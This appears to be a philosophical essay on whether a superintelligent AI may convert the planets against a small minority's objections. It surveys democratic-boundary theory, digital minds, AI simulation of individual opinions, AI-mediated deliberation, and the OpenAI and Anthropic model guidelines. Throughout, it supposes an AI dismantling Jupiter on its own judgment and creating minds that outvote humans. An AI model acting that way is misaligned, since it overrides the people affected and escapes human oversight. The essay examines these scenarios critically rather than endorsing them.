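An AI could leave the planets and telescopes in place but explain everything they show before people do. Mathematicians experienced something like this on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and the average solution took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by its public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human who had found one of the proofs would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

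Others thought that OpenAI had taken something from them. In September, after an earlier OpenAI result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal had warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed their letter. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, said that mathematicians pose problems largely for the new tools and questions they find while working on them, and that the AI skips this process, as reported in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures in their papers for fear that an AI will solve them first. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a show of power, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026), which also says that the release wiped out years of work and some students'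 thesis projects.

Mathematicians still have work to do. More than 3,600 of the problems the AI tried have no published solution. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a mistaken sign and revised 14 more. A writer in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. Somebody still has to work out what such proofs mean, but perhaps not for long, since an AI that can find a proof will probably learn to explain it.

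OpenAI had consulted nine mathematicians about how to publish. It released the AI's reasoning for ten of the problems and promised to pay for conferences on the results. These steps help people understand the answers, but they can't make a solved problem open again.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case in which machines do everything better than people can. He distinguishes two stages. In the first, nobody needs to work for a living, but people can still put effort into their hobbies, health and education. In the second, even these no longer require effort, because a drug could replace exercise and a direct change to the brain could replace years of study. Some purposes would survive because doing the thing yourself is part of the aim, as it is in golf. People could also take on artificial purposes, or keep up traditions that only they could carry on. Bostrom doubts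 that there will always be new fundamental truths to find.

How much this matters to the astronomer depends on what she wants from her work. If she wants to understand the planets, an AI that knows everything about them could be the best teacher she ever had. If she wants to work things out for herself, she needs the AI not to give her answers until she asks, much as people still enjoy chess although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. If she wants to tell humanity something it didn't know, the AI must either not look for the answer or not share it, which is a great deal to ask when the answer might cure a disease. Another civilisation may have proved all our theorems long ago, and that wouldn't spoil them for us, which suggests that the AI could know the answers as long as it didn't reveal them.

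Astronomy would remain open to human researchers for longer than mathematics. An AI can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but to see what an exploding star looks like from Earth, it has to wait for the light to arrive, as a human astronomer does.

### A taste, an interest or a right

The astronomer has a serious interest in Jupiter's survival and in being able to study it. This is more than a taste, like preferring coffee to tea. Someone who likes coffee will accept another cup that is just as good, but the astronomer wants to know about this particular planet, and a perfect copy would mislead her about it. She may also have spent 30 years studying Jupiter.

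It is less clear whether she also has a right. The strongest support in existing law comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which provides for "freedom of scientific investigation in outer space". It requires governments to act with due regard for one another and to consult before anything that might seriously interfere with others' work there. It also makes them responsible for what their companies do. But it doesn't guarantee that anything will be left to investigate, and it protects governments more directly than it protects astronomers.

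The treaty's distinction is sensible. A person can have a right not to be shut out of the physical world while it is there, even if she has no right to have all of it left unchanged. A right not to be shut out calls for binding conditions, such as quiet radio bands and limits on light and heat near observatories. In the conversion case, it also calls for a way out of the simulation and enough of the Earth to live on outside it. SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the NSF falls short because the company can break it without breaching its licence.

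A scientist's interest in the survival of the planets can be outweighed if preserving them would deprive others of enough, so the right size for a reserve depends on what the AI can reach. If it can reach billions of galaxies, keeping the whole Solar System would take almost nothing from others, and refusing to do so would treat her interest as worthless. If it can reach only the planets, she and the others have to bargain over how much to keep, but the AI should survey everything before it dismantles anything, and start with what scientists would miss least.

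Her claim to make the discoveries herself is weaker, because granting it in full would mean keeping other people ignorant. The AI could withhold answers only from those who don't want them. For questions with no practical use, such as exactly when Saturn got its rings, it could seal the answers for a century if nearly everyone was willing to wait. Anyone who unsealed an answer early would have as good a claim to know it as she has to look for it.

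## Who counts as affected

If an AI sealed an answer for a century, most of the people waiting at the end would have been born after the sealing, so nobody could have asked them whether they were willing to wait. The conversion case has so far included only the 8 billion people now alive, but a decision about all the planets would also affect people born later, animals, and any new minds the AI creates. Political theorists have two main rules for deciding who should have a say in a decision, and both have problems when an AI makes the decision.

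### Affected or bound

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray describe the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire uses a giant gun in Texas to fire sulphur into the atmosphere, where it cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Some places get milder weather or escape the rising sea, while others get worse storms. Fung and Gray note that even if the United States were well governed and its people fully supported the gun, people abroad would still have no democratic way to object. In the novel, one country sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping".

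Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so the whole world should have a say about the gun. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people a decision binds, as a law binds those who must obey it. Its defenders argue that a state, unlike a polluting neighbour, claims a right to people's obedience and may use force if they refuse. On this principle, Americans have a say about the gun because American law applies to them. A farmer abroad whose harvest fails has no say, because McHooligan hasn't ordered her to do anything.

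That is hard to accept, and there are real cases like it. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* describes the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. The whole city lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, but they had hardly any influence over where Sweden put the plant.

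The all-subjected principle does even worse in the conversion case. An AI that dismantles Jupiter with its own machines doesn't need to give anyone orders, so under this principle it would owe nobody a say. The 8 million objectors would gain a claim to one only if it forbade them to interfere. The principle suits states, which need people to obey them, much better than it suits a powerful optimiser that can act without anyone's obedience.

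### How everyone ends up on the list

The all-affected principle has the opposite problem. Suppose a town must put a rubbish dump either by a river or on a hill. A dump by the river would pollute a village downstream, so if the town chooses that site, the villagers should have had a vote. But their votes might have moved the dump to the hill, where it wouldn't affect them, and then they would have had no right to vote.

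The political philosopher Robert Goodin concludes that a town must include in a decision everyone whom any of its options might affect. Somebody also has to choose the options, so the town must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everybody should have a say on nearly everything. Dahl liked the principle but saw how far it could extend. He quoted a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

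Goodin accepts the conclusion but limits its effects. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he proposes a higher level of government that would decide only matters that cross borders, and he would put some private matters off limits to any vote. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, also notes that national democracies began with more modest steps, such as limiting a ruler's arbitrary power and making the ruler accountable. People could likewise limit what an AI may do long before they work out how to hold a worldwide vote.

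### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Suppose people disagree about who should vote on the conversion, and someone proposes a referendum to settle it. They then have to decide who may vote in that referendum, and so on without end. Arrhenius illustrates the problem with Northern Ireland. In 1998, voters there and in the Irish Republic approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. A traditional Unionist who was a sincere democrat might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or only Northern Ireland. An Irish nationalist, who could also have been a sincere democrat, would have called those borders arbitrary.

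Dahl and the political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't solve this problem. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal about who ought to have power. A voting method can't choose its own voters, but we can use an ideal to work out who they should be, and he thinks the all-affected principle is the best candidate. That seems right, but it means the list of voters has to come from an argument. An AI that held a worldwide referendum of adults would already have decided, without a vote, to leave out children, future people and whales.

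### An astronomer and a distant galaxy

An astronomer who studies Jupiter can claim to be affected by the AI's decision, and so can a woman who is upset to hear that the AI will rearrange a galaxy she will never see. Arrhenius would count a person as relevantly affected only if the decision makes her better or worse off in a way that matters for having a say. He gives the example of "nosy preferences". A man may be so disgusted by the books his neighbour reads that his well-being suffers, but he should still have no power over what the neighbour reads.

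This doesn't quite answer the woman's complaint, because an uninhabited galaxy isn't anyone's private business. Mark Warren, another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection, has a test that handles her case better. He counts only effects on people's ability to develop themselves and govern their own lives, and gives more weight to larger effects. The astronomer counts as affected because she has built her life around studying the planets, but the other woman probably doesn't, unless the galaxy plays a similar part in her life.

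Several theorists, including Arrhenius, think people's influence should be proportional to what they have at stake. In the conversion case, the objectors would then face the same threshold as with an AI that adds up gains and losses. Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. He prefers one vote each, because people who care little about one question will care more about another, so their stakes even out. That can't happen with the conversion, which is a single, irreversible decision.

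### People who do not exist yet

People born after the conversion would live with it for much longer than anyone who voted on it, and they would presumably be as capable of judging it as we are. But the decision also determines which people will be born. If the AI converts the planets, future people will grow up in the simulation and most will be glad that it did. If it doesn't, different people will grow up among the planets and be glad of that. Each possible population would vote for the decision that creates it, so the AI can't decide by counting their votes.

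One reply is to count only people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that under a strict version of this view, we would have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They expect most people to reject the strict version, and think one that gives some extra weight to existing people would have wider appeal.

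Some interests don't depend on who is born. Almost anyone alive in 2200 will want to avoid misery and to have choices left, and a proxy can argue for those interests now. Wales has had such a proxy since 2016, the Future Generations Commissioner, created by a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they plan for the long term. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow her recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way of meeting their goals.

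Wales's first Future Generations Commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, but she had no power to stop it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, against a planning inspector's recommendation. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. A proxy for future people also depends on the goodwill of living people. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

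### Animals

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts from the wishes of living humans only. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would have the AI extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, meaning any being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret would also include any creature that has a real chance of being sentient.

Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell object that this is unnecessary, because animals already count through the people who care about them. If people would care more about pigs after long reflection, the AI will find that out. Russell also doubts that people should build an AI that cares more about animals than they do. Moret answers by imagining an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes. Men might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves, but nobody would think it fair to make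 women depend on that. The analogy is strong, and factory farming suggests that animals would face an even bigger risk.

Yudkowsky also argues that programmers who added animals would be taking sides with people who care more about animals, and that animals' extrapolated wishes might be strange or violent. Moret replies that the proposal already includes infants and people who have never heard of AI, who are just as powerless as animals. Moret also argues that the victims of violent predators would have very strong wishes not to suffer.

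The strangeness of extrapolating animals' wishes is harder to dismiss. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like, and a squirrel that could weigh arguments about the Solar System would have little in common with a real one. We could instead protect animals without acting on their extrapolated wishes. In *Defining the demos* (2012), Ben Saunders argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only beings capable of action can have votes. For protection, he would look to limits on what anyone may do to others. One such limit, a ban on factory farming, would help a pig more than a vote would.

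Moret doesn't claim that including every sentient being is the best plan all things considered. An AI that created enormous numbers of minds and got their care slightly wrong could cause more suffering than one that never created them, and people who disliked the plan might react against it. Counting animals might not help to save the Earth for the 8 million. Moret thinks it plausible that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and an AI that agreed could treat this as a reason to convert the planet.

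### Could an AI be one of the affected?

AI systems might also have a claim to be included. Under the all-subjected principle, this depends on what it takes for a law to bind something. If being a legal person is enough, a government can create voters by declaring things legal persons. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

If a law binds only those who can follow it, it does not bind rivers but may bind some AI systems. A Dutch study in 2017 found that self-driving cars would struggle to obey traffic law because the rules were vague and sometimes conflicted, but AI has become much better at interpreting text since then. The strictest version of this condition follows Raz, who held that the law claims a right to be obeyed. On this version, the law binds only those who can judge whether that claim is justified. This takes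 moral judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have it or only imitate it.

The all-affected principle covers only beings with interests that a decision can harm. Whether a being can have experiences is a better test for such interests than whether it has goals or can plan its own life. Babies and many animals pass this test, and a conscious AI would too. A ban on chess programs would frustrate a chess program's goal, but a virus has goals in the same thin sense, and nobody thinks that viruses should vote. Some theorists count only beings that can plan their own lives, but that would leave out babies, whose interests clearly matter.

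Passing this test gives a being standing, but to have a say it must also be able to take part in the decision. A conscious AI with poor judgement would be like a small child, whose interests someone else has to protect. An AI with excellent judgement and no experiences might be a useful adviser, but it would have no interests of its own.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think it isn't obvious whether today's AI systems are conscious to any degree. They tentatively suggest that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. Anyone who denies this has to explain why the 7.992 billion people who accepted simulated lives would lose their standing in the conversion, since they would presumably become digital minds themselves.

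### A trillion new voters

Digital minds could also benefit much more than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Designers could give those minds more intense pleasures than any human can feel, or wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least 14 stars. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings super-beneficiaries and say that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to hand over all their resources to these beings and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

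Counting each mind equally, no matter how much it gains, doesn't solve the problem. If the AI creates a trillion minds, the 8 billion humans hold about 0.8 per cent of the total weight, and the 8 million objectors hold about one part in 126,000. The AI would need far fewer than a trillion, since 8 billion and one new minds could outvote every human.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, people must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Governments could make copies share their creator's vote, set quotas on new minds, or require a creator to deposit enough money to support each one. To enforce such rules, they would need to know what was happening inside privately owned computers.

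Moret suggests that the AI consider only the wishes of beings that exist when it decides, and count new minds as soon as they exist. It couldn't then justify a plan by pointing to a trillion easily satisfied minds that the plan would create. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest minimum shares for existing humans, such as control of 10 per cent of all accessible resources. The table applies that figure to votes and shows what each rule would do if the AI created a trillion minds.

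| Rule | Humans' share of the votes | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind counts equally | 0.8% | Create more minds |
| Copies share one vote, and all the new minds are copies of 1,000 originals | Nearly 100% | Make each mind slightly different |
| New minds count only once they exist | 100% at first, then 0.8% | Win one vote, then create supporters |
| Existing humans keep a fixed share | 10% | Ignore the rule, because humans are outnumbered |

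Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, much like the earlier bargain between expanders and homebodies. If 10¹⁸ stars are within reach, each person now alive would get 12,500 of them. If only the solar system's planets are within reach, humanity as a whole would get less than the mass of Mercury and couldn't keep the Earth.

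Outnumbered humans would also need somebody to protect their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether it is wrong to design minds to agree, and reply that programmers have to give a mind some preferences anyway. They also worry that privileges for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Their test is whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could do what digital minds can. Quotas on copying seem to pass, since we would surely limit births if people could have a baby every few minutes. A permanent share for humans is harder to justify this way, though they compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as disabled people and the British Royal Family.

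### Choices that designers cannot avoid

Moret quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who argued that designers have to settle standing (whose views the system includes), measurement (how it identifies those views) and aggregation (how it combines them) themselves, rather than leave them to the AI. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings has made all three choices, perhaps without noticing. Only people who rate the answers have standing, the ratings are the measurement, and the aggregation is whatever formula turns them into a single score.

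An AI deciding whether octopuses should count would need to consult somebody's views. If it consulted only humans, its designers would already have decided that octopuses have no say in the matter, just as the organisers of a referendum decide who may vote in it.

Designers can still choose to risk the mistake that is easier to correct. They can later give votes to a group they wrongly excluded, provided its members have survived. But they can't take back votes given by mistake to a trillion new minds, because those minds would hold 99.2 per cent of the total. Designers therefore have good reason to protect every being that might be sentient from serious harm at the start, but to be much slower to give out votes.

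## Whether an AI can speak for people it has not asked

If designers protect people without giving them a vote, someone else has to work out what those people want. An AI could try to predict what each person would say, or it could help people say it themselves. Researchers have tried both, with at most a few thousand people and on questions much less consequential than what to do with the planets.

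### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can answer for a particular person. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments from published studies. The researchers then gave the model one person's material at a time and asked it to answer further questions as that person would. Many of these questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the researchers dropped any that overlapped substantially with the interview. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own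 answers were.

The study's early headline result, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats, was that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own. People repeated their own answers only about four times in five, so the simulations were right less than 85 per cent of the time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that a model given only a person's demographic details scored 74 per cent on the same scale, so most of the 85 came from knowing roughly what such people tend to say.

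Park and colleagues have since repeated the predictions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the plain percentages for 150 survey questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
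| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were barely more accurate than guessing the most popular answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the person's consistency in repeating their own answers.

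Some of this success came from finding answers that people had already given. Participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and the interviews gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. People telling their life stories almost never say whether they would mind losing Jupiter, so an AI predicting their views on the conversion would have to infer them.

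It would also need to talk to her. Predictions were nearly as good when the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview (67.1 per cent correct instead of 69.4), which suggests that 24 minutes might be enough. But an AI that can talk to everyone on Earth for 24 minutes can spend one of those minutes asking about the conversion.

Other researchers have tried to make better use of the same information. A dataset called Twin-2K-500 holds 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, 88 of which are set aside as a test, according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026). In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small OpenAI model predicted 57.3 per cent of the test answers exactly when it had a person's full survey transcript, and 62.3 per cent when it had a shorter profile showing which earlier answers mattered for which question. In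 a second wave of the survey, the figures were 55.8 and 62.6 per cent. The gain is modest, but the profile also lets people check why the model made a prediction. An astronomer, for example, could point out that the model had taken her love of video games as a sign that she would enjoy the simulation.

### Finding one objector in a thousand

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an AI predicts what people with unusual views would say. An AI that predicted that everybody would accept the conversion would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and wrong about all 8 million objectors.

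Suppose instead that the AI studied each person and correctly classified 99 per cent of the objectors and 99 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than any model has done in these experiments. It would identify 7.92 million objectors, but it would also list nearly 80 million people who would accept, so only one in eleven people on the list would object. The list would still be useful, because the AI could ask everyone on it, about 88 million people. It would miss 80,000 objectors, who would need a way to come forward themselves.

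Models also tend to portray people as more ordinary than they are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many predictions stayed close to the population average. A guess near the average is rarely far off, so the errors looked small even when the model had learned little about the individual. GPT-4 did best, and much newer models might do better. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the survey questions, models produced claims that agreed with the question no matter whom they were meant to simulate. It attributes this partly to training based on human feedback, which brings models closer to widely accepted moral views and makes it harder for them to simulate people who reject those views.

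Richer information reduces this problem. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic details, its answers matched the person's own 61 per cent of the time and those of a simulation given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation's 64 per cent. But the simulated answers still varied less than the real ones, with 87 per cent of their spread, and were more strongly correlated with political ideology, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.26. Such a model will probably misjudge people whose objections don't fit a familiar set of political views.

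The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. That is reassuring for conservatives and liberals, who number in the tens of millions. It doesn't show how accurate the model would be for a group that makes up one in a thousand people, because a sample of 1,052 would include only about one member.

The economic games produced the most worrying result for the objectors. However much information the prompted model had about a person, it predicted her choices no better than guessing the average would. Its simulated players also leaned further than real ones towards whatever earned the most money. An astronomer who turns down a long and pleasant simulated life so that Jupiter can stay where it is gives up a large personal gain, and a model with this bias would tend to predict that the astronomer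 would take the offer. After training, the model instead overestimated people's generosity.

Predicting a whole population's answers is easier than predicting each person's, but it can still miss a very small minority. For new questions of a familiar kind, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average error equivalent to putting about 4.5 per cent of the answers in the wrong place, which is better than using the national figure for every group. But the objectors are 0.1 per cent of humanity, so an error of that size, 45 times their share, could miss them all.

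### When a stand-in counts as a representative

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, asked what would make an AI a good representative of a person. They point out that it needn't use the person's exact words, because some differences in wording don't affect the group's decision. Their test is whether the group would reach an equally good outcome with the AI as with the person it represents.

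More exactly, let π\* be how the real participants behave and π̃ how the group behaves with one or more stand-ins. Let τ be a procedure for reaching a decision, and *Q* a way of scoring its outcome for each participant. The measure of how badly the stand-ins represent people is

the largest difference, over all τ and *Q* considered, between the expected *Q* under π\* and the expected *Q* under π̃.

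Zero means that the stand-ins make no difference to how well anyone's interests come out.

Jarrett and colleagues studied 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in the participants' place and tested them on 462 people whose answers had not been used in training. One of these people supported a compulsory wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. A small trained model only agreed with the draft on this person's behalf, while a larger one also raised the worry about rich people leaving.

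Replacing participants' criticisms with ones written by the trained models made little or no difference to how much participants would probably have agreed with the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues estimated that agreement with another model instead of asking the participants. They accept that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative, and say their models are for simulating decisions and should not replace people's accountability for those decisions.

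When they replaced only one person's criticism, even the worst stand-in did nearly as well as the best. They think this is because the mediator tended to disregard outlying criticisms. If a procedure gives someone's views no weight, anything can represent her on this test, including a program that always agrees. The 8 million could therefore appear to have excellent representatives because the procedure would ignore their views. The formal definition addresses this by taking the largest difference over a range of procedures. A procedure that gave weight to dissent would expose the false agreement, but the experiment used only one procedure.

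Better representatives would make such tests more convincing. But even a perfect representative would not satisfy someone who thinks people need a real say, because it offers only hypothetical consent.

These experiments also cannot establish hypothetical consent if it depends on what people would agree to after learning more and thinking for longer. Researchers can compare a prediction with what a participant says, but they cannot interview a wiser version of that participant. They could test a small part of the idea by predicting how people's views would change after a week of reading and discussion, then checking the predictions after people have done it. A good result would support predictions about a week of thought, but it would give much less support to predictions about a thousand years of thought.

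### Asking with an AI's help

The mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment came from the "Habermas Machine", a system that Michael Henry Tessler and others at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses one model to draft possible group statements and another to predict how much each participant would endorse them. Participants then read and criticise the chosen statement. Like the simulations, the system predicts what people want, but here people can correct it.

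*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the main experiment, which involved 5,734 British residents in April and May 2023. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them higher for clarity and fairness, among other things. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56 per cent. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before.

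The system treated minorities fairly well. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised drafts gave minorities somewhat more than their proportional weight. This seems to conflict with Jarrett and colleagues' observation that the mediator disregarded outlying criticisms. Both could be true if it took account of a minority of two in a group of five but not of a single person with an unusual complaint.

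If the AI put all 8 billion people into random groups of five to discuss the conversion, only about one group in 200 would contain an objector. She would make up 20 per cent of her group, the smallest minority possible among five people, and might persuade the others to spare the Earth, but the other 199 groups would not hear from any objector. Somebody would then have to combine 1.6 billion group statements, nearly all of them written without an objector.

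*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise Americans' opinions, 1,000 at a time. Respondents had also said whether they considered their own view a minority one, and every model represented the majority's opinions better than the minority's. A set of 1,000 opinions about the conversion would include one objector on average, and an AI summarising them might easily leave her out.

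Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. It adds that people's endorsement of a statement isn't enough, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and change how the system used their contributions. This matters to an astronomer, for example, because everyone in her group might endorse a statement that humanity should "respect the scientific value of the planets", which would be compatible with scanning Jupiter and then taking it apart.

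Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a different method, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and shows where the groups disagree. The organisers turned the statements with broad support across the groups into a set of principles and trained a model on them. These principles overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic had written. The model performed as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less bias in tests about social groups.

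That is good evidence that the public can write workable rules for an AI. But the method keeps only what the groups agree on, and they disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights. The final principles therefore left out that question, which is the one the conversion raises.

Both methods also take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion goes on. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. A person who is invited to a meeting and sends a representative has had a say, provided she can read what it said and withdraw its authority. If an AI appoints the representative without telling her, she is in the same position as the people in the prediction experiments, except that they had agreed to take part.

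### What people accept

Experiments find that people are reluctant to let AI decide alone. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge ways of making European Union policy. Participants rated decisions by politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians working with AI as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to regard an AI that decided by itself as illegitimate. People can also be reluctant to give AI smaller roles. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that the 1,850 Germans in their experiment were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. If the reluctant people stay away, the discussion loses their views, and objectors might well be overrepresented among them.

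*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports a large number of experiments on decisions by human authorities. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether the decision went their way mattered far more. If that carries over to AI, nearly all of the 7.992 billion people who gain from the conversion would accept it without a vote, while the objectors would still reject it after one.

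These experiments measure whether people accept a decision. Esaiasson's result shows why that is a poor guide to whether anyone had the right to make it, since people who got what they wanted would be inclined to accept it either way. Starke and Lünich's participants instead judged a way of making decisions in general, so their answers may be a better guide to what people think on reflection. But 572 people's views on the EU are weak evidence of what 8 billion people would think about a superintelligence.

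In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent combines people who would allow the technology one day with people who never would, and these groups would disagree about whether to build an AI that really was safe. In a survey published in 2025 by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, 55 per cent of 5,410 American adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, as did 57 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed.

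These polls suggest that many Americans want to limit AI and have more control over it, but they don't show that a majority would give an astronomer a veto. In a poll of 2,000 people, about two would share her view of the planets, far fewer than the margin of error.

### The rules that developers write

The companies building the most capable systems have published what they want those systems to do, including how to treat people who aren't their customers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users, and finally default guidelines that users can easily override. Text the model comes across while working, such as a web page or someone else's email, has no authority by default.

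Suppose an agent is buying up water rights for a company, and a farmer downstream emails to ask it to stop. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent may take her email into account as information but doesn't have to obey her. Her main protection is the rules against causing serious harm "to users or others", which cover harm to her but don't give her a say in the agent's decision.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope it has agreed on with the user, and it should prefer reversible actions and minimize side effects. Taking Jupiter apart would be an extreme violation of the second principle. The first doesn't help the farmer or the astronomer, because the agreement is only with the user.

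Several of OpenAI's rules would count against the conversion. The Model Spec says that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. If two of the Spec's fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing, which would leave the planets as they are. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. An AI that followed this rule would never treat its own conclusion that people would be better off as a reason to propose the conversion. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an update to the Spec on 29 October 2026 with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight.

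The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 puts not undermining legitimate human oversight first among Claude's priorities. It tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, but not to represent them. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for instance, it shouldn't lie to the seller. The constitution also asks Claude to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to take objectors seriously. That is close to Scanlon's test, and the astronomer would do better under it than under a majority vote.

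The constitution is more specific about power than the Model Spec. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether anything holds them to account, and whether they act openly. A few people using Claude to convert the planets without asking anyone would fail at least the first two tests.

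Claude can refuse to help someone take power illegitimately, but it shouldn't seize control to stop them, because it must not undermine legitimate oversight. This limit seems sensible, since an AI that overrode people whenever it judged their power illegitimate would itself be deciding for everyone. It also means that Claude's refusal protects people only as long as those seeking power need its help.

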